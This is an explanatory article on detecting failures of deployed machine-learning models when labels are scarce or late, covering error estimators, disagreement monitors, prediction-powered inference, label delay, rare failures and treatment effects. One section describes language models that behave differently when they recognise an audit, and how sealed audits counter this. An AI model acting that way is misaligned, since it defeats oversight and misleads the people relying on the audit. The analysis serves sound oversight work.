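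An error estimator can predict a model's errors without being able to correct them. If the model does well overall but fails on a few recognisable groups of cases, the estimator only has to recognise those groups, which can be easier than finding the right answers for them.

Amoukou and colleagues use the estimator only to separate cases with large errors from the rest, because the error sizes it predicts may be far off, especially after a shift. For the same reason, they don't take the simplest approach, which would be to feed the predicted errors into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in place of the true ones. Their method requires a threshold on the true error to define what counts as large, and another on the predicted error to determine which cases the monitor flags.

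To choose them, the developers try a grid of pairs on labelled data and compute each pair's power and false discovery proportion. Power is the share of large-error cases that the monitor flags, and the false discovery proportion is the share of flagged cases whose error is not large. The developers discard every pair with a false discovery proportion above a limit, here 20%, and choose the pair with the highest power from the rest.

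Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labelled cases have large errors, and that the chosen pair flags 88 cases, 72 of them correctly. The power is 72%, the false discovery proportion is 18%, and the 16 false discoveries make up 1.6% of all cases. In deployment the operators see only the share of flagged cases. If it rises to 20%, they subtract the 1.6% and conclude that at least 18.4% of cases have large errors. The reasoning is

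share with large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake.

The full test replaces the observed shares with bounds that allow for sampling error, and uses a confidence sequence for the share of flagged cases.

Amoukou and colleagues propose two versions. The cautious one compares the 18.4% with the 10% of labelled cases that had large errors. Because the estimator finds only 72% of such cases, their true share has to rise from 10% to nearly 14% before this version can raise an alarm, even with unlimited data. The more sensitive version compares the 18.4% with 7.2%, the share of labelled cases that had large errors and were also flagged. It detected harm much better, and the main experiments use it. However, its guarantee covers only the errors that the estimator finds. If those became more common while others became rarer, the monitor could raise an alarm even though the total hadn't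 grown.

#### How good the estimator has to be

The error estimators in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments were poor. Their R-squared, the share of the variation in the errors that they explained, stayed below 0.3. The researchers trained models on four datasets covering house prices, bicycle rentals, consumer credit and a health survey. They left out most of the training cases with high or low values of one feature, or all the cases in one category, so that each model would be weak on that group. They then gradually brought the group back, as if it were new in deployment.

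Even so, the monitor flagged 40% of the large-error cases with the weakest estimators and 90% with the best. In deployment, its power was about the same as on the labelled data, and its false discovery proportion was almost always below 25%, although it reached 40% in some runs.

A further experiment with photographs shows why ranking errors works better than averaging their predicted sizes. Amoukou and colleagues showed a network 4,990 randomly chosen images, then switched to mostly blond men, on whom it did poorly. Their error estimator had an R-squared of 0.35. When they averaged its predictions, the alarm came much later than it did with the true errors, but when they tracked the share of cases above the threshold, the monitor behaved much as it would have with the true errors.

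They then ran both methods on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in the four tabular datasets. The threshold method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison is imperfect because a shift counted as harmful for a method only if that method detected it when given the true errors. By that definition, 2,971 shifts were harmful for the threshold method and 1,218 for the averaging method.

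Amoukou and colleagues tested both methods on American census data. They trained a classifier on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. They counted any rise in error, however small, as harmful for both methods. The threshold method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its alarms came an average of about 430 cases after the change. Averaging the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful shifts. The threshold method misses about half of the harmful shifts, so it can't replace observed outcomes, but its alarms are worth investigating because few are false.

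#### The assumption behind the guarantee

The example subtracted the 1.6% share of false discoveries found in the labelled data, because no one can count false discoveries in deployment without labels. The guarantee against false alarms therefore assumes that, at every point in deployment, the average share of cases flagged by mistake since monitoring began is no larger than it was in the labelled data.

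A harmless change can violate this assumption. If the bank's new customers resemble people whose payments the classifier used to get wrong, but their payments are easy to classify, the monitor will flag more cases without any increase in errors.

Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption with the true labels of their test data and found that it held in about half of the shifts, both artificial and natural. In the other half, the share of mistaken flags exceeded the permitted level, often by less than one percentage point. They measured this at the end of each run, but the assumption has to hold throughout. They also show that subtracting the excess from the lower bound would restore the guarantee, but operators don't know how large the excess is. Operators can instead set a tolerance wide enough to absorb it. An excess of one point could cause false alarms when the tolerance is zero,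 as in these experiments, but would matter less to a bank that tolerates a rise of three points.

### Disagreement among plausible models

Another proxy is whether the many models that could fit the same training data about equally well agree on a new input. If they agree, the training data largely determine the answer, but if they differ, the deployed model's answer depends partly on chance during training.

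D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring) uses this to raise an alarm. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) give the deployed network a final layer that learns a probability distribution over its scores instead of a single set of scores. Sampling from this layer yields many slightly different sets of predictions without retraining.

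Before deployment, the developers draw a batch of held-out inputs, sample many sets of predictions for it, and compute how often each set differs from the network's usual answers. They record the highest of these disagreement rates and repeat the procedure with many other batches. In deployment, the monitor computes the same maximum for each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the recorded values. As long as the distribution of the data doesn't change, about 10% of batches will set off a false alarm. In deployment, the monitor needs neither labels nor the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to share.

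Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of the monitor that searches all plausible models for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The proofs cover classification into two classes under covariate shift, which leaves the correct rule unchanged. That rule is itself a plausible model, so if accuracy falls, at least one plausible model must disagree with the deployed one more often than before. Given enough cases, the idealised monitor detects the fall in accuracy with high probability, as long as the maximum disagreement also rises.

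That last condition can fail when the deployed model is poorly trained. Some plausible models then already disagree with it a great deal on the original data, so the maximum disagreement may not rise even though accuracy has dropped. The chance of an alarm is then at most on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many cases arrive.

It is harder to show that more disagreement means more failures. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. But disagreement between two models is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that distance, and the condition is impossible to meet when the input distribution has changed. The guarantee of few false alarms therefore applies to changes that leave disagreement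 among plausible models unchanged, and a harmless change that increases disagreement can still set off an alarm.

#### Results on images and patients

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets with a known drop in accuracy, using batches of only 10, 20 or 50 cases. On microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain their slides differently, it raised an alarm in 89% of tests with batches of 10 and 99% with batches of 50. At the same batch sizes, it detected the drop in 40% and 74% of tests on a newly collected version of a standard photo dataset, and in 38% and 69% on heart-disease records from different hospitals. The heart-disease results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. D3M also needs careful tuning, because a poor choice of the setting that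 controls randomness in the sampled predictions can make it raise alarms on healthy data too.

They also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They trained another model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients outside that age range. Its performance fell clearly, and every method, including D3M, detected the change.

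An experiment by Amoukou and colleagues shows the danger of harmless disagreement. They tested Detectron, an earlier monitor that trains new models to disagree with the deployed one, on the health survey, with no shift in the first 1,300 cases. With batches of 1,000 of these unshifted cases, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 runs. With 8,593 cases, including shifted ones, it detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The error-estimator method detected 74%, with 4% false alarms. The comparison uses one dataset, comes from the designers of the error-estimator method, and leaves out D3M, which sets its alarm level differently.

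### A monitor with and without the outcome signal

The experiments so far compare proxies with one another or with a hidden record of the true errors. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) ran the same monitor with and without an outcome signal, which measures more directly what a monitor loses by relying on proxies.

Cao and colleagues had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including playing two arcade games, managing a simulated online service, and compiling a daily report from several apps. The finished programs ran on their own. The researchers then changed the environment. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, one change made the divers swim away from the submarine. The researchers counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score.

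Their general monitor first records 20 normal episodes of each program to calculate the usual range of simple statistics, such as how often each type of object moves, appears or vanishes, and how each recorded number changes. Where the program can detect its own successes, the monitor also records the lowest success count among the normal episodes at each point. It raises an alarm when any of these measures leaves its usual range.

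The table shows how often the full monitor and its two parts raised an alarm in Seaquest, for 295 combinations of program and change in which the program failed and 705 in which it kept working.

| Signals used | Failing programs | Working programs after a change | Episodes without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 73% | 3% |
| Statistics of behaviour only | 94% | 71% | 3% |
| Success count only | 65% | 10% | 1% |

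Removing the success count raised the share of failures the monitor missed only slightly here, from 3% to 6%. In Kangaroo, the other arcade game, the share rose from 12% to 24%, but that is a difference of about four failures out of 34. In the simulated service, the monitor missed none of the 46 failures with or without the count. Cao and colleagues conclude that the monitor's result does not depend on the success count.

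The larger problem is in the middle column. The behaviour statistics reacted to almost any change, and most changes did no serious harm. When the full monitor raised an alarm on a changed Seaquest case, the case was a failure only 36% of the time. This figure overstates the problem a little, because a program that lost 40% of its score still counted as working, and its operators might well have wanted to know about the loss.

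The success count's 65% is also a poor measure of how well outcomes can detect failure, because the count raised an alarm only when it was lower than any seen in normal play at the same point. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when an episode's successes fell below half of the program's normal average, did much better. It missed 7% of the 168 failures of the Seaquest programs that contained their own checks, and raised an alarm for 11% of the programs that still worked. The general monitor missed 5% of the same failures but raised an alarm for 69% of the working programs.

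Whether so many unnecessary alarms are acceptable depends on how much is lost by responding to each one. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day runs of the simulated service in which the environment changed and an alarm called the agent back to repair its program. Over 48 such runs, including those in which the program kept working, the programs achieved 63% of their normal output when no one called the agent and 89% when the general monitor did. The monitor called the agent in 83% of the runs. If one day's output is subtracted for each call, the 89% falls to 81%, which is still better than having no monitor. After that subtraction, the calls slightly reduced net output for the programs that had kept working.

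The daily report task most needed a proxy, because the program could not check whether its report was correct. The general monitor raised an alarm for 36% of failing programs and 37% of working ones on this task, so an alarm was no evidence of failure. The changes affected formats, identities and nested data, none of which the monitor recorded.

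## The case for correcting proxies with a sample of checked cases

Someone who read a few dozen of the daily reports would have noticed that the general monitor's alarms did not help identify failures. Most operators can check only some of their cases. They can score every case with a proxy, have people check a small random sample, and use that sample to estimate the proxy's error.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The name is recent, but Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that the method's main formulas match older estimators from survey statistics, one of which dates from the 1970s.

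### The estimate, term by term

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a week and a judge model marks each one as a success or a failure. People check a random 100 of them. The judge marks 9% of the 9,900 unchecked answers as failures. Among the 100 checked answers it marks ten, but people find only six failures. The judge's share is therefore four percentage points too high on the checked answers, and the estimate subtracts those four points from its share on the rest:

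9% + (6% − 10%) = 5%.

In general,

estimated failure rate = average proxy on unchecked cases + (average outcome on checked cases − average proxy on checked cases).

The first term is the figure a proxy-based monitor would use. The bracketed term is the proxy's average error on the cases where the truth is known.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions of the sampling. Chance alone decides which answers people check, so the judge's expected share of failures is the same in both groups. Call that share *m* and the true failure rate *R*. The expected value of the estimate is

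m + (R − m) = R.

This is true however poor the judge is, because the judge's share cancels out. If a judge marks every answer as a failure, the estimate is 100% + (6% − 100%) = 6%, which is the failure rate among the checked answers.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how much the correction matters. They used a language-model judge to compare translation systems and computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference in quality between two systems. Intervals based on the judge alone were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Correcting the judge with human scores for a small sample brought that figure close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those based on the human scores alone.

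### What a proxy is worth

Being right on average is a modest achievement, because the checked sample alone is right on average too. The proxy is useful only if it brings single estimates closer to the truth, and a noisy proxy can do the opposite. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore give the proxy a weight *w*:

estimate = average outcome on checked cases + w × (average proxy on unchecked cases − average proxy on checked cases).

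A weight of 0 removes the proxy from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier formula. In the example, the judge marked 10% of the checked answers and 9% of the others, which suggests that the checked sample contained slightly more failures than usual. A weight of 0.5 lowers the estimate from 6% to 5.5%. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the term in brackets averages zero.

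The best weight is the one that minimises the variance, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Suppose people check *n* cases and there are so many unchecked ones that the proxy's average over them is practically exact. Then

variance = (σ_Y² − 2w·Cov + w²·σ_F²) / n,

where σ_Y² is the variance of the outcome from case to case, σ_F² is that of the proxy, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. This expression is smallest when w = Cov / σ_F². Substituting that weight gives

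variance = (σ_Y² − Cov² / σ_F²) / n = (1 − ρ²) · σ_Y² / n,

where ρ = Cov / (σ_Y σ_F) is the correlation between proxy and outcome. The checked sample alone has a variance of σ_Y² / n, so the proxy multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Put another way, *n* checked cases become worth n / (1 − ρ²).

With 100 checked cases and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of labels is 100 / 0.64, or about 156. The 56 extra labels are a useful but modest gain for a monitor. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 labels are equivalent to only 110, while with 0.9 they are equivalent to 526. If there are only 15 unchecked cases for each checked one, the 156 falls to about 151.

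A reasonably accurate judge can have a low correlation with the outcome when failures are rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a formula for this correlation based on the failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of successes that it passes. The table applies the formula to a judge that catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of successes.

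| True failure rate | Correlation with the outcome | What 100 checked cases are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 | 122 |
| 8% | 0.65 | 173 |
| 50% | 0.76 | 236 |

At a failure rate of 2%, about three quarters of the answers that this judge marks as failures are successes, so its marks are a poor guide to how many real failures a sample contains. The judge therefore helps least when the system rarely fails. Chen and colleagues explain that no other unbiased method does better with the same information when outcome and proxy are both yes-or-no and the samples are large.

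### Choosing the weight from few labels

The best weight depends on the covariance between proxy and outcome, which operators must estimate from checked cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues say their method always improves on intervals from labels alone. Mani and colleagues object that the proof holds only in the limit of very many labels, and that people use the method because they have few.

If the proxy and the outcome both follow a bell curve, using the proxy with n labels improves the estimate only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. Below that, errors in the estimated weight add more variance than the proxy removes. With 20 labels, though, even a completely uninformative proxy raises the variance by only about 5%.

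A more serious problem is that the estimate can look more precise than it is. When the same labels set the weight and produce the estimate, the usual formula always gives a smaller variance than it would for the labels alone, even if the true variance has grown. The estimate can also become slightly biased. On a protein dataset with a correlation of 0.81, intervals computed this way from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone. The problem is worse when failures are rare, since 100 checked cases at a failure rate of 2% contain about two failures to learn from about how the proxy behaves.

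The remedy is to set the weight using data that are not used for the estimate. Mani and colleagues analyse a version that splits the labels in half, sets the weight on one half, computes the estimate on the other, and then swaps the halves. This removes the bias, but for bell-shaped data with 20 labels it raises the necessary correlation from 0.24 to 0.35. A monitor can more simply set today's weight from cases that people checked earlier.

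### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (ICML 2026) adds this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's label-only test. At each step the monitor receives a small labelled batch and a larger unlabelled one. A second model guesses the right answer to every case, and the deployed model's scores against those guesses are the proxy. The monitor then computes the weighted estimate above for that step and averages the estimates from all steps so far to estimate the running risk.

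The weight is

w = Cov / [(1 + n/N) · σ_F²],

where *n* and *N* are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases. The extra factor lowers the weight when unlabelled cases are scarce. The monitor calculates the covariance and variance from a window of recent steps, 60 in most of the experiments, and leaves out the current one. If the current labels could influence the weight, the terms that cancel in the proof might no longer do so.

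Like the label-only test, the monitor raises an alarm when L_t > U_S + ε, and its probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. But it now computes both bounds, L_t and U_S, from corrected estimates.

Unlike Amoukou and colleagues' proxy-only monitor, this one needs no assumption about how often the proxy is wrong in deployment, because it measures those errors with fresh labels at every step. The researchers call the guarantee assumption-free. This is slightly overstated, because the label-only test's assumptions still apply, and the labelled cases at each step must come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones.

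#### The cost of rescaling

The lower bound works only for values between 0 and 1, and a corrected estimate can fall outside that range. Suppose the weight is 1 and people check one case per step. If that case fails but the proxy rates it a success, and the proxy rates every unchecked case a failure, the estimate for the step is 1 + (1 − 0) = 2. If the outcome and all the ratings are reversed, the estimate is −1. The monitor therefore compresses the range from −w to 1 + w into the range from 0 to 1, which divides the distance between any two values by 1 + 2w.

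With a weight of 1, a failure rate three points above the alarm line ends up only one point above it. Chance variation shrinks by the same factor, but the part of the bound's safety margin that depends only on the range does not. The proxy shortens the delay only if it reduces the variance enough to offset that fixed part.

Under the paper's approximate formula for the delay, rescaling can remove much of the judge's benefit. Suppose a system fails in 8% of cases, the alarm line is 5%, and each step has one checked and 15 unchecked cases. At the variance-minimising weight, the judge from the table reduces the variance by about 40%. With the bound tuned as well as possible in each case, this would shorten the delay by about 32% if no rescaling were necessary. With rescaling, the delay falls by about 11%.

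### Detection times

The researchers compared their combined monitor with one that used only labels and one that used only proxies. Each step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. In the first experiment, a network classified small photographs as noise was gradually added, and a much deeper network supplied the guesses. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the label-only monitor at about step 800. The proxy-only monitor never raised one.

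The combined monitor was therefore about 160 steps late instead of 200, which saves 40 labels and spares 640 cases in total. In a second version, the researchers used the deployed network's own confidence as the proxy and measured the loss as the squared distance between confidence and the true label. The alarms came at about steps 760 and 790, so the proxy gave a small advantage even without a second model.

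In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions from several standard test sets, and from step 200 the researchers added questions that it could not answer correctly. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500, and the label-only monitor about 250 steps later, at about step 530.

The alarm came earlier with a better judge, at about step 450 on average when GPT-4.1 supplied the guesses and 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest judge. When the researchers fixed the weight at 1, these averages rose to 461 and 528, so the weakest judge gave almost no advantage over labels alone. In further tests with inaccurate proxies, the adaptive version performed about as well as the label-only monitor, while a fixed weight could make the combined monitor slower.

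The third experiment simulated a radio receiver whose decoder was set up for signals arriving from a certain direction. As the direction drifted, the decoder made more mistakes. Each block of transmission contained one known symbol, which served as the label, and 32 unknown ones. The decoder's own output was the proxy. The combined monitor again raised its alarm earlier on average than the label-only monitor.

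The gains are consistent but modest, and the settings were favourable. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, compared with 5% in the running example. A stricter setting would make every monitor slower to raise an alarm. The labels also arrived immediately.

Operators can already get this kind of monitor as software. glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library, simulates an assistant that has 100 conversations a week. A judge model scores all of them, and people check a random 20. The limit is set at 30% of conversations containing invented information. While the true rate stayed at 28%, the monitor raised no false alarms, whereas computing a new 95% confidence interval each week raised them in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15, but the monitor didn't raise an alarm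 until week 38. The simulation's settings imply that about 55% of that week's conversations contained invented information. The monitor was this slow even with a 30% allowance for false alarms, partly because it tracks the average since the start.

### Why chance has to choose the cases

The correction works only if the checked cases are representative of the unchecked ones. Mani and colleagues note that this is true when the labelled cases are a random subset of the whole dataset. Operators may prefer to check cases where the model has low confidence, because each check is then more likely to find a failure. This is a sensible way to find failures to fix, but it makes the checked cases a poor basis for estimating how many failures there are overall.

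Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 low-confidence answers a week, of which 23% fail, and 9,000 high-confidence ones, of which 3% fail. That makes 230 + 270 = 500 failures, or 5% overall. If the failure rate of the high-confidence answers then rises to about 6.3%, there are about 800 failures a week, or 8%, but people who check only low-confidence answers still find that 23% fail. A correction based on their checks would miss the increase, because all of it is in the high-confidence answers.

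Operators can still check doubtful cases more often if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection and they weight each result by the inverse of that chance. Suppose people check 50 answers from each group. Each checked low-confidence answer then represents 20 answers, and each checked high-confidence answer represents 180. On average they find 11.5 failures in the first group and 1.5 in the second, which gives the correct total of 11.5 × 20 + 1.5 × 180 = 500. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that one choice of the weight in their method reproduces a standard version of inverse-propensity weighting that also uses predictions.

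However, targeting low-confidence answers can easily go too far. With 100 random checks, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Checking 50 low-confidence and 50 high-confidence answers raises it to 2.3, because the estimate then depends heavily on the one or two high-confidence failures that people happen to find. The best split, about 21 low-confidence and 79 high-confidence answers, lowers it to 2.0. Even that split reduces the number of checks needed by only about a fifth, and choosing it requires knowing roughly how often each group fails.

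Small groups of users are a better reason to depart from simple random sampling. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a system whose failure rate must stay within 5%. It fails in 15% of cases for a group that makes up 1% of its traffic, and in 2% of cases for everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases has an 85% chance of passing this system. That is correct for the overall rate, but the audit contains only about four cases from the group. To have a good chance of confirming that a group of this size is within the limit, auditors need 312 of its cases, which would take a random sample of about 31,200. Choosing the 312 directly from the group takes far less work, and weighting the results keeps the overall estimate correct.

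### Systems that recognise an audit

Even choosing tasks at random isn't enough if the system behaves differently when it is being checked. deVadoss cites research in which language models changed their behaviour when they inferred that someone was testing them. This could happen in an audit that uses separately prepared test cases.

In one synthetic study, deVadoss calculates the consequences. An auditor checks 400 cases and certifies the system if at most 11 fail. If the system recognises none of the test cases and its true failure rate is at or above the 5% limit, it passes at most 2.5% of the time. deVadoss then assumes that the system recognises some of the test cases and fails 60% less often on those. The table gives the probability that a system passes even though its true failure rate is above the limit.

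| True failure rate | Recognises every test case | Recognises half | Sealed audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 74.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| 8% | 37.1% | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 12.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

In the sealed audit, the auditor chooses 400 live cases at random before the first one arrives and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, a coded record that hides the choice and prevents the auditor from changing it later. The system handles its traffic as usual, and the auditor then judges the chosen cases and reveals the list. Since the system can't distinguish the chosen cases from the rest, its failure rate is the same on both.

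All the figures come from the binomial formula and the assumed 60% reduction, so they show how much damage could result when a system recognises an audit, but not how often real systems do so. In practice, the sealed audit also requires someone who can judge a live case after the event, which is hard if the evidence has gone. The system must not be able to detect the checking while it works, and the operator must not control the verdicts. deVadoss has no statistical remedy if the operator does control them.

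A proxy can offer some protection when an audit isn't sealed. Suppose a system fails in 6% of unchecked cases but only 2.4% of checked ones. With a perfect judge and a weight of 1, the corrected estimate is 6% + (2.4% − 2.4%) = 6%, the true rate for unchecked cases. If the judge instead marks the same share of cases as failures in both groups, the estimate is 2.4%. Operators can compare the judge's average on the two groups. If the difference is too large to be chance, the checked cases aren't typical, and the correction can't be trusted.

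## Whether failures are seen soon enough and in full

Outcome counts and corrected proxies both depend on someone finding out which cases failed. The main objection to them is that operators often find out too late. Take the bank whose classifier handles 1,000 payments a day and goes from a failure rate of 2% to 8%. If its outcomes arrive after 60 days instead of 30, the extra failures before the first affected outcome double from 1,800 to 3,600. In general,

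extra failures before the alarm = rise in failure rate × cases per day × (label delay + days needed to collect evidence).

The betting monitor needs about 400 cases to detect a failure rate of 8%. At 1,000 cases a day, that takes less than half a day and adds only about 24 extra failures to the 3,600 that occur during the label delay, so a more sensitive test would hardly help. At ten cases a day, collecting the evidence takes 40 of the 100 days before the alarm, but only 60 extra failures occur in total. Label delay therefore causes the most extra failures in systems with heavy traffic.

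Financial institutions face a further wait because they test and manually validate new software before releasing it. Solozobov estimates that they can take six months or longer to confirm a suspected problem.

### Signals that arrive during the wait

Solozobov's framework for fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk sorts the available proxies into seven categories and describes what each can miss.

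| What the monitor tracks | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The spread of the model's scores | Fraud changes but the scores look the same |
| The spread of the inputs | The right answers change for the same inputs, or the inputs change harmlessly |
| The model's uncertainty | The model stays confident after the right answers change |
| Disagreement between models | All the models make the same mistake |
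| Complaints, manual reviews and overruled decisions | They come days or weeks late, and staffing or policy also affects them |
| Outcomes that arrive early | Reporting speeds up or slows down, or the early outcomes are not typical |
| Approximate labels from rules or outside data | Their errors build up, and criminals can learn to avoid the rules |

Early outcomes are the most direct answer to label delay because they are real outcomes. Suppose 40% of failures normally come to light within ten days. At a failure rate of 2%, a day's 1,000 cases should produce eight early reports. If 32 arrive instead, the operators can divide by 0.4 to estimate 80 failures, a rate of 8%. They learn of the rise 50 days sooner, which can prevent up to 3,000 extra failures. But the calculation depends on the 40% staying the same. If a new app lets customers report problems twice as fast, 16 early reports arrive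 and the estimate doubles to 4%, although the failure rate is still 2%.

Solozobov tested only the first three categories, using 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days of data and ran the monitors over the next five 30-day periods. One version of the test added random noise to three of the 52 monitored inputs, a second combined noise with altered labels, and a third left the inputs unchanged but relabeled a growing share of the fraudulent payments as legitimate. The combined proxy score deviated from normal in all five periods in both versions with noise, but in none when only the labels changed.

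The last result was certain in advance, since no monitor can detect concept drift without outcomes when the inputs stay the same. The perfect detection in the other two versions is also less impressive than it looks, because the monitors reacted to noise that did little harm. In the first period, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.179 with the noise alone and 0.178 without it. In the last period, the noise lowered the F1 score from 0.142 to 0.123, while the relabelling, which the monitors missed, lowered it to 0.008, partly because it left so few frauds to find.

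The framework also rates how far operators can still rely on their evidence. One component, freshness, equals e^(−0.02t), where *t* is the age in days of the latest confirmed outcomes. It falls to 55% after 30 days and 30% after 60. In a simulation without drift, the overall rating dropped below the minimum of 0.5 after about 32 days. That figure depends on Solozobov's chosen decay rate and minimum, and on a test classifier that was weak from the start. Whatever the exact figure, operators should verify real outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap they can tolerate.

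### Rare failures

Even prompt outcomes say little about failures that are very rare. If a system fails with probability *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

deVadoss uses the same formula for audits that find no failures. For 3,000 cases it gives about 0.1%. After 3,000 cases without a single failure, the operators can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At 1,000 cases a day, that still allows one failure a day.

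To support a failure rate limit of 1 in 100,000, a team would need about 300,000 cases without a failure, or 300 days of traffic at 1,000 cases a day. deVadoss treats a result as valid only for the exact configuration the auditor tested, including its prompts and tools, so each new version would restart the count. Someone also has to check all these cases, and a team that checks 100 a week needs 30 weeks to check even 3,000.

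Detecting a rise in the failure rate is easier than proving that a system is safe, but it can still be slow. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day, the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 cases, and the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. A betting monitor designed for this change needs about 2,700 cases on average, which contain about three failures. If the outcome of every case is known immediately, detection takes less than three days. If only 100 cases are checked each week, it takes about half a year, and the system produces about 170 more failures than the limit allows in that time.

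A proxy can help people find these failures. If 1 in 1,000 cases is a failure, the judge from the previous section, which catches 80% of failures and passes 95% of successes, marks about 5% of cases as failures. People who check only the marked cases find a real failure about every 63 checks on average, compared with every 1,000 if they choose cases at random. They miss the 20% of failures that the judge passes, but if one failure can cause serious harm, finding the first one early may matter more than knowing the failure rate precisely.

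### Failures confined to a small group

The overall failure rate can be low even though the system works badly for some users. In deVadoss's example from the previous section, the failure rate is 15% for 1% of the traffic and 2% for the rest. The overall rate is therefore only 2.13%, and the system usually passes an audit of 400 random cases. It is even more likely to pass a larger audit, which measures this acceptable overall rate more accurately. The table shows what happens as the group with the higher failure rate grows.

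| Group's share of traffic | Overall failure rate | Passes an audit of 400 | Passes an audit of 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 85% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 33% | 91% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 4% | 9% |

The overall rate stays within the limit as long as

group's share < (limit − rate for everyone else) / (group's rate − rate for everyone else),

which here is (5 − 2) / (15 − 2), or about 23%. Nearly a quarter of the traffic could fail at three times the limit without breaching it overall. A group of 1% could fail every time, and the overall rate would still be only about 3%. Average confidence has the same weakness, since a few doubtful cases hardly affect the average.

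Operators can run a separate monitor for each group. At 1,000 cases a day, a group that makes up 1% of cases supplies ten, and a betting monitor needs about 50 to detect a failure rate of 15% against a limit of 5%. That takes five days if every outcome is available immediately. Monitoring 100 such groups increases the risk of a false alarm, so each monitor can have only a hundredth of the 5% allowance for false alarms. The monitor's wealth must then reach 2,000 instead of 20 to raise an alarm, which takes about 115 cases, or between 11 and 12 days. The added delay is modest for covering every group, but it grows steeply when people check only a sample of cases, as the previous section showed.

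The operators also have to choose the groups before they look through the failures, because otherwise they will find clusters that arose by chance. They can't monitor a group that their data don't identify, such as people who speak a particular dialect.

### Outcomes changed by the response

Acting on a prediction can change the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital system called TREWS, which estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. If the antibiotics prevent shock, the warning looks like a mistake.

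Suppose the system warns about 100 patients, of whom 30 would go into shock under standard care. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 30 cases. Only ten patients go into shock, so the warnings appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 30%, and they would appear even less accurate if the doctors prevented more cases.

Feng and colleagues explain why an obvious remedy, monitoring only the patients who received no extra treatment, can mislead. Doctors tend to treat the patients with the highest predicted risk, so the untreated ones are mostly low-risk. The mix of untreated patients also changes as doctors' trust in the system rises or falls.

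Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of low-risk patients and 20% of high-risk ones, and that 800 of every 1,000 patients are low-risk. Its true error rate is 5.6%. If doctors treat half of the high-risk patients, the error rate among the 900 untreated patients is 4% (16 + 20 = 36 errors). If doctors come to trust the model and treat 90% of the high-risk patients, the rate among the 820 left untreated is 2.4% (16 + 4 = 20 errors). The model seems to have improved, although only the doctors' behaviour has changed. If they later lose trust and go back to treating half, the rate rises to 4% again and may set off a false alarm.

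Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with the same predicted risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, the monitor tests whether the share of untreated patients who become ill has changed. A change in how many patients doctors treat at each risk level then no longer matters by itself, as long as one of two conditions holds.

One assumption is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. If doctors also use other information, such as a patient's age, the monitor can adjust for that too, if it is in the records.

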